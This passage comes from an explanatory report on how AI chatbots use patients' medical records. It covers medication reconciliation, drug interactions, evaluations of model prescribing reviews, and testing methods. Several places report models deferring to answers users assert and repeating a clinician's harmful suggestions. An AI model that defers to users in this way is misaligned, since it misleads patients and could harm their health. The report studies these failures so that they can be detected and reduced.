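The effect of a false statement also depended on its supposed source. Statements attributed to a clinical guideline or another authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, compared with 53 points when no source was given and 4 points when the sentence began "The patient states that". Statements attributed to patients also had much less effect on the other two models.

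Discounting what a patient says is sensible when the patient is guessing the answer to an exam question. But patients know some things better than anyone else, such as whether they took a tablet this morning. If models discount everything attributed to a patient, they may also discount a true correction and keep relying on the out-of-date entry. This is an inference from the experiment, which didn't test patients' statements about their own medicines.

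A model could also make the opposite mistake and accept a user's claim too readily. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite earlier research in which models deferred to answers their users asserted. In a consumer chatbot, the patient is the user and writes "I stopped warfarin", whereas a clinician's assistant might receive "patient reports stopping warfarin" in a note. A model could give too much weight to the first and too little to the second. Developers could test this by giving a model a true correction and a matching false one, each in both forms.

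### When an earlier judgement outlasts the evidence

An AI product can add its own out-of-date entries. If a chatbot saves a note that a user's chest pain is probably muscular, the note may influence its answer when the pain returns with breathlessness.

Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied this kind of influence in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At intervals during each patient's first day, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. It made each estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

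For the main model, Qwen3-8B, adding the earlier assessment made the new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error also rose for all seven other models tested, by at least 0.4 percentage points.

The researchers then kept the patient's data the same and changed only the earlier risk figure. Raising that figure from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26 points on average. An earlier figure could reasonably have some influence if it reflected information no longer in the input, but the researchers had chosen this one themselves, so it contained no information about the patient.

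The model's risk estimate also changed more when breathing measurements worsened than when they improved. Making them much worse raised the estimate by 45 points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by 26. This was partly because many estimates were already low and couldn't fall much further, but some difference remained after the researchers allowed for that. Someone recovering from an illness might therefore keep getting advice meant for a sicker person.

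Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier assessment might be inaccurate or outdated didn't solve the problem. Its estimates moved slightly less towards the assessment, but the share that became less accurate rose by four percentage points. A stricter rule worked better. Software used the estimate made with the earlier assessment only if the patient's measurements had clearly changed in the same direction, and otherwise used the estimate made without it. This removed almost all the extra error, but the software accepted only 6% of the estimates made with the earlier assessment.

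All eight were small models that anyone can download, and Qwen3-8B started out barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. Leading chatbots may handle their earlier conclusions better. Even so, a product can avoid much of the risk by saving what the patient reported and when, such as "chest pain after lifting boxes, 3 March", and having the model reach a new conclusion each time.

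### Medication reconciliation

Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's recorded medicines with what they take and resolving the differences. Hospitals do it when patients arrive, move between wards or go home, because mistakes are common at those points. A 2005 study cited in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) found that more than half of patients admitted on four or more regular medicines had at least one unintended difference between their medicines at home and their hospital orders. Nearly 40% of these differences could have caused moderate to severe harm.

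The most thorough version is called a best possible medication history. A pharmacist or other trained interviewer asks the patient whether they take each medicine on the list, at what dose and how often. The interviewer also asks about products that aren't on the list, including vitamins, creams and anything bought without a prescription, and may consult pharmacy records and other doctors. In the US trial, these interviews took up to an hour. Bosch-Lenders and colleagues also recommend "brown-bag" reviews, in which patients bring in all their medicines. A chatbot user could similarly photograph the boxes, though the photos still wouldn't show which medicines they take.

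Gionfriddo and colleagues tested an app meant to make checking medicine lists quicker. It combined the clinic's list with pharmacy data, and patients could remove medicines they had stopped and add missing ones, much as users of Health in ChatGPT can. Of the 7,342 patients who used it, 55% removed at least one medicine but only 8% added any. People seem to find it easier to recognise a medicine they have stopped than to remember one missing from the list.

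The lists were no more accurate at clinics with the app than at those without it. Patients liked the app, and one said that seeing the names reminded them of medicines they had stopped months earlier. But staff found it slow and a poor fit with their work, and didn't always use it. The clinics without the app also already had some of the same information in their record system. Patients' corrections may therefore still be useful, even though collecting them did not lead to more accurate lists in this trial.

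### Keeping the patient's account separate from the record

Pator notes that developers have begun to use language models for reconciliation. One difficulty is deciding what to do when the patient contradicts the record. Many AI memory systems replace an old fact with the user's latest statement. That works for a change of address, but a casual remark about "not bothering with the heart tablets this week" could erase a prescription the patient still needs. But a system that always follows the record keeps advising someone as if they still took a medicine they stopped last year.

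In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Verily, a health technology company, propose keeping two separate streams of information. One holds what the patient has reported, and the other is a copy of the clinical record that the AI can read but not change. The system works in the background of a conversation:

1. A language model picks out new facts from the patient's message and adds them to the patient's stream, with dates.
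2. A second step compares each new fact with a summary of the clinical record, which also includes dates.
3. It labels the result as an agreement, a contradiction, a gap in the record, or something with no medical relevance.
4. For a contradiction or an important gap, it lists the record entries involved, rates the seriousness and marks any immediate danger.
5. Other software decides whether to ask the patient, alert a clinician or save the matter for the next appointment.

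The model's second instruction step is to consider the age and type of each entry. A two-year-old medicine list gets less weight because prescriptions change often. An old allergy entry keeps its full weight because ignoring a real allergy could be fatal.

Trusting a recorded allergy is a sensible default, but it has a drawback. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* notes that penicillin allergy records are often inaccurate, and that patients with such a record tend to receive broader antibiotics, which is associated with more resistant infections. An AI product shouldn't dismiss a recorded allergy because the patient doubts it, but it can suggest asking a doctor about allergy testing.

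Pugh and colleagues tested the design with text messages between 26 real patients and their health coaches. These messages contained few medical conflicts, so the team generated a synthetic patient record for each person and added 243 invented conversations, each containing a discrepancy. GPT-4o did the extracting and comparing.

| | Given the correct facts | Extracting the facts itself |
|---|---|---|
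| All discrepancies detected, GPT-4o | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| Safety-critical discrepancies detected, GPT-4o | 86.7% | 75.9% |
| All discrepancies detected, GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 56.4% |

In the second column, which is closer to real use, GPT-4o missed 20 of the 83 safety-critical discrepancies. In half of those cases, it had caught the problem when given the correct facts but lost the important detail when it had to extract the facts itself. For example, it could merge a remark about skipping a particular medicine into a general note about the patient's lifestyle and drop the medicine's name. Keeping the patient's exact words alongside the extracted fact could help later steps recover such details.

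The newer GPT-5.4 stored facts more faithfully than GPT-4o and repeated itself less, but it was worse at recognising discrepancies, more often classing them as agreements or as irrelevant. Different instructions might fix that. The experiment shows that software can find many conflicts, but not how much the separation contributes, because it did not compare the design with a system that overwrites old facts. Real patients are also vaguer than the invented ones, who were written to reveal a specific problem.

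### A routine for checking entries

The evidence on errors supports a four-step routine that an AI product could follow before relying on a record, though none of these studies tested all the steps together.

1. **Date each entry.** Record when someone first made it and when anyone last confirmed it. Copying it into a new note doesn't count as confirmation.
2. **Confirm the decisive entries.** Ask about those that would change the answer if they were wrong, and leave the rest alone.
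3. **Treat absence as unknown.** A missing diagnosis may mean that the patient is healthy, that nobody has tested them, or that another clinic holds the result.
4. **Keep both accounts.** When the patient and the record disagree, save both statements with their dates and sources until someone resolves the difference.

Suppose a 74-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her connected record covers one hospital and lists 11 current medicines, but only a few facts matter for her question.

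| What the record contains | What remains uncertain | What the chatbot can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, marked as current, last prescribed 14 months ago | Whether she still takes it or has switched to another blood thinner | "Do you still take warfarin or any other blood thinner?" |
| Aspirin allergy from 1998, with no reaction described | Whether she had a true allergic reaction, which could make ibuprofen dangerous too | "What happened when you took aspirin?" |
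| No kidney disease, and no kidney test for three years | Whether her kidneys are healthy | "Has a doctor mentioned kidney problems or tested your kidneys recently?" |
| No over-the-counter medicines | Whether she already takes a painkiller | "Have you taken anything for the knee so far?" |

It is reasonable to ask someone with a sore knee four questions, and the chatbot can suggest a cold pack while it waits for the answers. If she doesn't know an answer, the chatbot should assume the more dangerous possibility and direct her to a pharmacist.

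Suppose she replies that she stopped warfarin in the spring. With both her reply and the record in the context, the model can ask why she stopped. If her doctor replaced warfarin with apixaban, a newer blood thinner, ibuprofen would still raise her risk of bleeding. If she stopped on her own because of the blood tests, she may have lost her protection against a stroke, which is far more urgent than her knee, and she needs to contact her doctor that day. A system that overwrites the record with her reply would delete the warfarin entry and might tell her that ibuprofen is now safe, while one that trusts only the record would repeat the warfarin warning without finding out why she stopped.

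The chatbot can also draft a message asking the hospital to correct its list, so that the old entry doesn't return the next time the chatbot copies her record.

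## Weighing several conditions and medicines together

Even when every entry in a patient's record is correct, the right treatment for one illness may make another worse. Doctors face this difficulty too, and clinical guidelines don't always help them because each usually covers a single disease.

### Why guidelines conflict

Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, counted the conflicts between 12 guidelines from NICE, which sets clinical guidance for the NHS in England. A family doctor and two pharmacists listed the long-term medicines that NICE recommended for type 2 diabetes, heart failure and depression. They looked these up in the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines, and noted any serious warnings about using them in patients with the other conditions, or alongside medicines that NICE recommended for any of the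 12 conditions.

| Guideline | Conflicts with another condition | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Potentially serious interactions between medicines | Of these, mentioned in the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 133 | 2 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 111 | 0 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 89 | 1 |

Kidney disease causes most of the conflicts between a medicine and a patient's other conditions, because the kidneys clear many medicines from the body and damaged kidneys let them build up. In about half of these cases, the patient could still take the medicine at a lower dose. Chronic kidney disease is common in people with heart failure (23%) and type 2 diabetes (14%).

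The formulary grades an interaction by how serious the harm could be, not by how likely it is, so doctors can prescribe some of these pairs with monitoring. NICE has also since replaced many of the guidelines. But Dumbreck and colleagues concluded that a guideline on paper could never cover more than a minority of the possible interactions, and called for interactive tools.

Following several guidelines at once also leads to long medicine lists. *Managing Medications In Clinically Complex Elders* (Steinman, 2016) reports that nearly 20% of people aged 65 and over who live at home take ten or more medicines, a number that guidelines for just a few conditions can easily produce. In interview studies reviewed in *Deprescribing medications for older adults in the primary care context*, family doctors complained that guidelines encourage them to keep prescribing and don't explain when to stop.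 They also pointed out that the underlying trials rarely include older people with several illnesses. An AI model that has learned the guidelines well may therefore be too ready to add treatments.

### A question about knee pain

Suppose a 74-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain, causing a stroke. He takes apixaban to prevent clots, and ramipril and a diuretic (a water tablet) for his blood pressure. He has linked his record to a chatbot and asks what he can take for a painful knee.

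Without this man's record, a chatbot would probably suggest ibuprofen or naproxen, paracetamol, ice and gentle exercise. But ibuprofen tablets could harm him in several ways.

| On his record | What ibuprofen tablets could do |
|---|---|
| Apixaban | Cause serious bleeding, because ibuprofen irritates the stomach and makes platelets less sticky while apixaban slows clotting |
| Ramipril and a diuretic | Cause sudden kidney injury |
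| Chronic kidney disease | Damage the kidneys further and raise potassium in the blood |
| High blood pressure | Raise it further |

The danger to his kidneys comes from three medicines acting together. Ibuprofen narrows the small vessels that carry blood into the kidneys' filters, ramipril widens the vessels that carry it out, and the diuretic reduces the volume of blood. All three lower the pressure that drives filtration, and kidneys that are already damaged are less able to compensate.

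The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells patients on apixaban not to take ibuprofen or aspirin unless a doctor has agreed. emc's *Eliquis 5 mg film-coated tablets*, the official UK prescribing information for a brand of apixaban, reports a trial of people with atrial fibrillation in which 1.8% of those on apixaban had a major bleed each year, compared with 3.4% of those who also took aspirin. The difference is 16 more people in every 1,000. This is only a rough guide to the risk with ibuprofen, because aspirin is a different drug and the people taking it may have been at higher risk anyway. Switching to naproxen wouldn't help, since a single 500 mg dose increased the body's exposure to apixaban by about half.

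Many patients take these combinations. The People's Pharmacy's *beware mixing xarelto or eliquis and otc pain relievers* cites a 2020 survey of more than 700 people on apixaban, a third of whom took, daily or most days, an over-the-counter product with a potentially serious interaction.

The man has safer options. The NHS allows paracetamol with apixaban, and at normal doses it doesn't strain the kidneys as ibuprofen does. He should avoid the soluble kind, which contains a lot of salt. Paracetamol often does little for arthritis, so he might also ask a pharmacist about an anti-inflammatory gel, which puts much less of the drug into the blood than tablets do. Exercises to strengthen the leg don't interact with any of his medicines.

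### The results still needed

The chatbot can recommend paracetamol straight away, but it needs recent results to judge whether his current treatment is safe. The prescribing information for ramipril on emc advises monitoring kidney function and potassium when a patient starts it while on a diuretic. The type of diuretic also matters because some, such as spironolactone, make the body retain potassium. MedsInfo's *Tritace PI*, the Australian information for a brand of ramipril, refers prescribers to a warning about combining these diuretics with ramipril.

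The chatbot should also check the apixaban dose, because too much would add to the risk of bleeding. For atrial fibrillation, the usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. According to emc, doctors should halve it if at least two of these apply:

- The patient is 80 or older.
- The patient weighs 60 kg or less.
- The patient's blood creatinine is 133 micromoles per litre or higher.

They should also halve it if creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is between 15 and 29 millilitres a minute. If the man weighs 82 kg and his creatinine is 140, the standard formula for men gives:

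(140 − age) × weight × 1.23 ÷ creatinine = (140 − 74) × 82 × 1.23 ÷ 140 ≈ 48 millilitres a minute

He meets only one of the three criteria and his clearance is above 29, so 5 mg is the right dose. If he weighed 58 kg, he would meet two, and the right dose would be 2.5 mg. The chatbot therefore needs to know his weight and when it was last measured.

Some possibilities need a clinician:

- **A hot, red or very swollen knee.** It could be an infection, bleeding into the joint, or gout, which diuretics can bring on. He needs to be seen the same day.
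- **Signs of bleeding.** The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *High risk medicines*, NHS advice for health professionals, lists increased bruising, prolonged bleeding, and blood in the urine or stools, and considers them particularly important in older people and those with kidney disease.
- **Missing or worsening blood tests.** The chatbot can't order a test or decide what to do about a high potassium result.
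- **Pain that continues despite these measures.** A doctor might consider a short course of anti-inflammatory tablets with a medicine to protect the stomach, but would have to weigh the bleeding and kidney risks first.

### If he has stopped taking apixaban

Suppose the man then mentions that he no longer takes apixaban. A chatbot that checked only for an interaction between ibuprofen and apixaban might tell him that ibuprofen is safe. But he should still avoid ibuprofen because he has kidney disease and takes ramipril and a diuretic.

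As with the woman who had stopped taking warfarin, the chatbot should next ask why, because he may now be unprotected against a stroke. He still has atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, and emc lists apixaban as a treatment for people with atrial fibrillation who have a risk factor such as high blood pressure.

| Reason for stopping | What follows |
|---|---|
| His doctor replaced it with another blood thinner | Ibuprofen still carries a risk of bleeding, and his medicine list needs updating |
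| He had a serious bleed | Ibuprofen could cause another, and a clinician needs to confirm the plan for preventing a stroke |
| He paused it for an operation | He needs to ask the surgical team when to restart, which should be as soon as it is safe |
| He ran out, or decided to stop | He needs to contact his doctor or pharmacist that day |

The advice in the last row is based on an NHS England leaflet (2023) that tells patients not to stop apixaban without talking to their doctor or dentist. PDR, a US drug reference, advises doctors to consider another blood thinner if they stop apixaban for any reason other than bleeding or a completed course. Someone who has missed one dose can take it straight away and carry on as before. But the chatbot shouldn't tell a patient who has gone several months without apixaban to restart it on his own, because his kidney function may have changed and he may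 need a different dose.

### The NHS medicines study

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* used real records to test gpt-oss-120b on this kind of problem. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 for anyone to download. Researchers from the UK government and several universities chose 300 patients, many with records that suggested a prescribing hazard, from an NHS region with 2.1 million adults. They excluded 23 because of poor data, which left 277.

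The model received each patient's coded diagnoses, medicines and results in date order, but no clinical notes or reference books. It listed any problems with the patient's medicines and proposed what to do. A clinician specialising in medicine safety then assessed its output. The system was meant for clinicians, not patients.

| What the model had to do | Patients |
|---|---|
| Flag patients who had a problem | 206 of 206 (100%) |
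| Leave patients without a problem unflagged | 59 of 71 (83.1%) |
| Identify every problem correctly | 121 of 206 (58.7%) |
| Identify every problem and propose the right action | 71 of 206 (34.5%) |
| Give a fully correct output, including "no action needed" | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but identified both the exact problem and the right action for only about a third. Most of the other outputs were partly right. For example, of the 121 patients whose problems it identified correctly, it proposed a partly suitable action for 46 and an unsuitable one for four.

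### The types of failure

The researchers found 178 failures among 148 patients and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too confidently on incomplete information | 51 | Pausing methotrexate, a specialist medicine, without asking the specialist, which could cause a relapse |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Treating a blood pressure of 130–140 over 60–80 as a problem in an 80-year-old without diabetes |
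| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets as a duplicate, when the patient needed both strengths to make up the dose |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Mistaking Monomil XL, a heart medicine, for an opioid |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopping the antidepressant duloxetine at once instead of reducing it gradually |

The other four types add up to 153 failures of context, about six for every factual error. The researchers conclude that giving a model more medical knowledge would not fix most of its mistakes.

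That ratio depends on how the researchers classified the failures. They counted missing folic acid for patients on methotrexate as overconfidence, although it could equally be a gap in knowledge. The model also recommended a lower dose for a 68-year-old man who took 5 mg of apixaban twice a day and had a creatinine of 135, although he met only one criterion for a reduction and needed two. The researchers treated this as applying a threshold too rigidly, but it may also have been a gap in knowledge. Halving his dose could have left him less protected against a stroke.

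In a case similar to the knee-pain question, an 82-year-old woman with kidney disease was using ibuprofen gel while taking a diuretic and candesartan, which acts much like ramipril. The model recommended stopping the gel immediately because of the risk to her kidneys. The clinician disagreed because far too little ibuprofen reaches the blood from a gel to have that effect. The model's advice reflected the danger of combining these medicines but did not account for the ibuprofen being a gel.

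In their instructions, the researchers had told the model that doctors often combine tablets of different strengths, and that it should not recommend preventive medicines for very frail patients, yet it got both wrong. They had also required it to recommend a specific action and not simply refer the patient to a specialist, which they acknowledge may have contributed to its overconfidence.

### How much harm the failures could cause

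A clinician graded the harm that would probably result if someone followed each faulty recommendation without checking it. They expected no harm from 48.3% of these failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. Moderate harm meant needing further treatment or suffering permanent damage. They rated one failure as potentially severe and none as likely to cause death.

In the potentially severe case, a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and heart failure was taking verapamil, which can worsen heart failure. The model advised stopping it immediately. But verapamil also slows the heart, and she may have needed it to control her atrial fibrillation. Before stopping it, a doctor would have to find out why she was taking it and consider a safer replacement.

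In total, about 14 failures could have caused moderate or severe harm, roughly one for every 20 patients. The researchers deliberately included many patients at high risk, so the rate might be lower among ordinary patients. It might be higher in emergencies, where a wrong decision can do more damage than in a routine medicine review.

### Complex patients and repeated runs

The model did worse with more complicated patients. The researchers combined the clinician's marks into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and the number of long-term conditions. Together, these three measures explained only 10% of the variation in scores, so patients on few medicines could still get poor answers. Adding a line that described the patient as White, Asian or Black did not significantly change the scores.

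The researchers also ran the model ten times on the same records and used an AI rater to score the results. For a typical patient, the gap between the best and worst scores was more than half the scale. Results were highly consistent for only 14% of patients. A clinician who ran the model twice for the same patient could therefore get quite different advice.

Running a model several times can also be a safeguard if software keeps only the recommendations that recur. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 difficult published cases, using eight models with various settings. They gave the models a clinician's reasoning that included harmful suggestions. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the suggestions that could lead to death. When the researchers kept only recommendations that appeared in more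 than half of 20 runs, the rate fell to 5.3%. For suggestions that could cause moderate harm, it fell from 54.6% to 23.0%.

The method can't remove a mistake the model makes every time, such as misunderstanding how a gel works. It could also discard good advice that appears in only a few runs.

### Limits of the NHS study

A single clinician marked all 277 cases and could see the model's output while marking, which probably made the model look better than it was. When the researchers ran the model again, it flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged before, but cleared only 62.9% of those it had previously cleared. They calculated that a new run would agree with the clinician about whether there was a problem for roughly 88% of patients. The run the clinician saw agreed for 95.7%, which suggests that seeing the output influenced the marking and makes the perfect detection rate doubtful.

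The clinician may also have marked some correct advice as wrong. In one published case, the model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, and the clinician disagreed because her estimated ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke was only 7.8%. But doctors use that estimate for people who don't yet have heart disease. UK guidance recommends statins for most people who already have it, so the model was probably right.

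The records also contained no notes and covered only part of patients' hospital care, so the model often couldn't tell why a doctor had chosen a medicine. The clinician saw the same data and had to infer the reasons too. A model that could read the notes or ask the patient might do better.

gpt-oss-120b is now well behind the leading models. The researchers also tried three smaller open models, including one with extra medical training, and all three did worse. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer didn't help, because it then raised more false concerns.

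### Newer models on similar tasks

*RxEval* tested more recent models on 1,547 prescribing decisions from the records of 584 US hospital patients. For each decision, the model received the patient's history up to that point and chose from a list of medicines, each with a dose and a route such as tablet or injection. The list contained what the doctor had prescribed and five wrong options, each of which would suit a slightly different patient. For example, a wrong option might be an antibiotic that treats the patient's pneumonia but contains penicillin, to which the patient is allergic.

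GPT-5 chose exactly the right set of medicines 48.7% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the newer GPT-5.4, 46.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was right 69.2% of the time when the patient needed one medicine, but only 6.0% of the time when the patient needed seven or more.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 46.9% in the NHS study because the tasks and marking differed. *RxEval* also treats the doctor's prescription as the only right answer, so a model loses the mark if it leaves out a medicine that another doctor might have left out. A physician checked 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly unsuitable, so choosing one was usually a real mistake.

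When the researchers repeated the patient's allergies at the end of the input, the models corrected 85.4% of the cases in which they had chosen a medicine despite an allergy. They had probably overlooked the allergy entry rather than lacked knowledge of the danger. Other mistakes were failures of reasoning. For example, GPT-5.4 chose a magnesium drip for a patient whose high creatinine pointed to poor kidney function, although the kidneys clear magnesium from the body.

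Software designed for prescribing may also reduce known hazards. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) describes a system called SEMPA and checks its recommendations against two standard lists of medicines that older people should usually avoid. SEMPA's recommendations broke the rules on those lists about 60% less often than those of RETAIN, an older system, and included 34% more of the treatments that guidelines call for, such as a blood thinner for atrial fibrillation. The comparison was with other software, so it doesn't show how SEMPA would compare with a doctor.

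### What an interaction database can catch

Pharmacies and clinics have long used databases of known interactions between medicines. A database checks every pair of medicines and gives the same result each time. Ten medicines make 45 pairs, which are tedious for a person to check but easy for software. A database can also look up which medicine a brand name refers to, which would have prevented the mistake about Monomil XL.

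But advice about two medicines may not suit a patient's other medicines and conditions. Patient.info's *Can I take Apixaban and Ibuprofen together?* warns against the combination and recommends paracetamol, which is right for the man with the sore knee. EviGrade, another online checker, suggests celecoxib as one alternative for long-term pain. Celecoxib is less likely than ibuprofen to cause stomach bleeding, but it can harm the kidneys in much the same way. EviGrade prompts users to add their other medicines, which might reveal the problem with ramipril and the diuretic. To take account of his kidney disease, a checker would also need the diagnosis and preferably his latest test result.

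Databases also repeat vague advice from their sources. *The Development of Practice Recommendations for Drug-Disease Interactions by Literature Review* reports that official product information sometimes gives too little evidence for its warnings, which can lead to vague recommendations. For example, emc advises care when combining apixaban with anti-inflammatory medicines, but a patient needs to know whether taking one anti-inflammatory tablet is acceptable. The Specialist Pharmacy Service tells professionals to review such interactions case by case.

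The NHS study offers some evidence on how simple rules compare with a model. The researchers used eight rules to find patients at risk, such as anyone taking an anti-inflammatory medicine despite a stomach ulcer. The clinician agreed that the hazard needed action in about 70% of the 73 cases the rules flagged. He or she agreed in every case of anti-inflammatory medicines with an ulcer, but in only 50% of cases of methotrexate without a recent liver test. The rules therefore raised some false alarms, but the model missed the specific hazard in 9 of the 52 cases in which the clinician had confirmed it.

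This is a good reason to use a database and a model together. The database can supply a list of known hazards, so that identifying them doesn't depend on the model's recall. The model can then take account of the dose, the route, the test results and the patient's answers. If it dismisses a warning, it should give the reason so that a clinician or pharmacist can check it.

### Goals of care

The best choice of medicines also depends on what the patient wants from treatment. The NHS study included an 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and frailty. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart medicines. The model recommended restarting all four.

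For a younger, fitter person, that might have been right. But statins, for example, prevent heart attacks over years, so she might not live long enough to benefit, while she could have side effects straight away. The clinician saw the withdrawal as appropriate end-of-life planning. The coded record did not give the reason, so this was also an inference. She might have stopped the tablets because of side effects, or because nobody had renewed the prescription. The model would have done better to ask why than to recommend either course.

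Patients' goals could also change the advice about knee pain, even if their records list the same diagnoses and medicines. A man who expects to live for many years has good reason to protect his kidneys. Someone in the last weeks of life might accept a risk of kidney damage or bleeding to be able to walk to the garden, and a doctor could reasonably prescribe an anti-inflammatory tablet.

Few records state such goals in a form that software can find. A chatbot could ask whether the patient cares most about relieving pain, living longer, staying independent or taking fewer tablets, then pass the answer to the clinician who will decide.

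### Stopping medicines and changing them in the right order

Patients on many medicines often benefit from stopping some, but models seem better at identifying medicines that might be stopped than at deciding which to stop. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 626 medicines taken by 92 emergency patients aged 65 and over. The model first looked for published rules that might apply to each medicine, then used the patient's record to decide whether to recommend stopping it.

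GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it found a relevant rule, but only 47% of the time when it recommended stopping a medicine. Just over half of its errors came from complicated conditions and exceptions in the rules, and 39% from unclear or missing information. In one case, it recommended stopping warfarin because the patient's blood was slow to clot, which is the drug's intended effect. The model's stated confidence hardly helped to identify its mistakes. GPT-4o is an old model, but the NHS study found a similar gap between identifying a possible problem and recommending the right response.

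Stopping a medicine suddenly can be harmful, even when the patient should come off it. In the NHS study, a 76-year-old woman with memory problems and constipation was taking amitriptyline, which can worsen both. The model correctly identified the medicine as unsuitable but recommended stopping it immediately. The clinician noted that she would need to reduce it over several weeks.

In another case, the model advised a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity to stop her contraceptive pill and then discuss alternatives. It had identified a real problem with the pill, but stopping it before arranging a replacement would have left her without contraception.

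The order can be exact, as it is when switching blood thinners. According to emc, a patient switching from warfarin to apixaban stops warfarin and waits until a clotting test called the INR falls below 2 before starting apixaban. Warfarin takes days to wear off, so starting apixaban too early could cause bleeding. A patient switching from apixaban to warfarin takes both for at least two days, then has an INR test and continues both until the result reaches 2. Warfarin takes days to start working, so stopping apixaban first would leave the patient at risk of a stroke. According to PDR, more strokes occurred in trials when patients with atrial fibrillation switched from apixaban to warfarin.

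An AI assistant for clinicians could set out a change like this as a dated plan, with the blood test and the person responsible for each step. It could also suggest changing one medicine at a time where possible, so that the cause is easier to find if the patient feels worse. A patient's chatbot can't arrange the tests or supervise the change. If the man with the sore knee asks whether he still needs his diuretic, the chatbot can help him write the question to his doctor and remind him to keep taking the tablets until he gets an answer, unless he becomes ill. Vomiting or diarrhoea could quickly dehydrate him, and ramipril and the diuretic could then injure his kidneys even without ibuprofen. He would need to ask a doctor or pharmacist that day whether to pause them.

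## Testing the system before release and monitoring it in use

Advice about ibuprofen can harm someone with kidney disease because the model never received the diagnosis, received it but didn't use it, or used it but got the risk wrong. A single overall score for a product doesn't show which of these failures occurred. A reviewer can find out by asking the same questions repeatedly and changing only the patient information the model receives.

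### A test with four versions of the record

| What the model receives | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|
| No record | How safe the product is for people who connect nothing, and whether it asks for missing facts |
| Short profile | Whether a few facts are enough |
| Full record | Whether more detail helps or distracts |
| Full record with planted errors | Whether the model notices a mistake, or asks before relying on the entry |

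A reviewer could plant an error in the case of the 74-year-old man with the painful knee by deleting kidney disease from his list of conditions but leaving three abnormal kidney tests among his results. A careful response would take those tests into account. In another case, the reviewer could mark a blood thinner as current although the patient stopped it months ago, and check whether the response includes a question about it.

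The test could run as follows:

1. Collect questions from patients who agree to share their own records. Include some emergencies, and some questions that a record shouldn't affect.
2. Before anyone sees an answer, have clinicians write down what a safe answer must include and which mistakes would be dangerous.
3. Put each question to the finished product with all four versions of the record and identical instructions. Run each combination at least five times.
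4. Shuffle the answers. Two clinicians score each one for harm, omissions and grounding, without knowing which version of the record the model had.
5. Report the worst run for each case as well as the average.

Identical instructions, which Google's experiment lacked, make the four versions comparable. The repeated runs matter because answers vary. When a model answered the same HealthBench question 16 times, its worst score could be a third below the average, according to TechRound.

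Clinicians should judge harm and omissions against the patient's true situation, but judge grounding, meaning whether the record supports the answer, against the record the model received. The record and the true situation can differ when testers plant errors in the record. For example, the statement "Because you take apixaban" is grounded if the record lists apixaban, but it is wrong for a patient who has stopped taking it.

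The clinicians will sometimes guess which version produced an answer anyway, since one that mentions apixaban probably came from a model that had the patient's record. That guess is less likely to affect their scores if they answer specific questions, such as "Does this answer recommend an anti-inflammatory tablet?", than if they rate general quality.

### Two calculations for reading the results

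Clinicians in Google's experiment scored answers to 95 questions. Suppose another product got through a test of that size without one harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 95 independent cases is (1 − p)⁹⁵. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)⁹⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.031, or about 3%

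A test with no harmful answers is therefore still consistent with a true rate of up to about one harmful answer in 32. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no harmful answers. Repeated runs of the same case don't count as extra cases, because ten answers about one man's knee provide little evidence about other patients. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the questions people ask.

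The second calculation concerns software that checks records or answers for problems. In the NHS medicines study, the model flagged every patient who had a problem (a sensitivity of 100%) and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who didn't (the specificity). About three-quarters of the patients had a problem, so 94% of its alerts were right. Now suppose a clinic runs the same checker on 1,000 patients, of whom only one in ten has a problem:

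- All 100 patients with a problem trigger an alert.
- Of the 900 without one, 16.9% also trigger an alert, which makes about 152 false alarms.
- The share of alerts that are right is 100 ÷ (100 + 152), or about 40%.

The checker is no worse than before, but six in ten of its alerts are now false, and busy staff may start to ignore them. Clinics most need to know how common the problem is among their own patients, and a company that reports only sensitivity and specificity leaves this out.

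### The *Nature Medicine* test of ChatGPT Health

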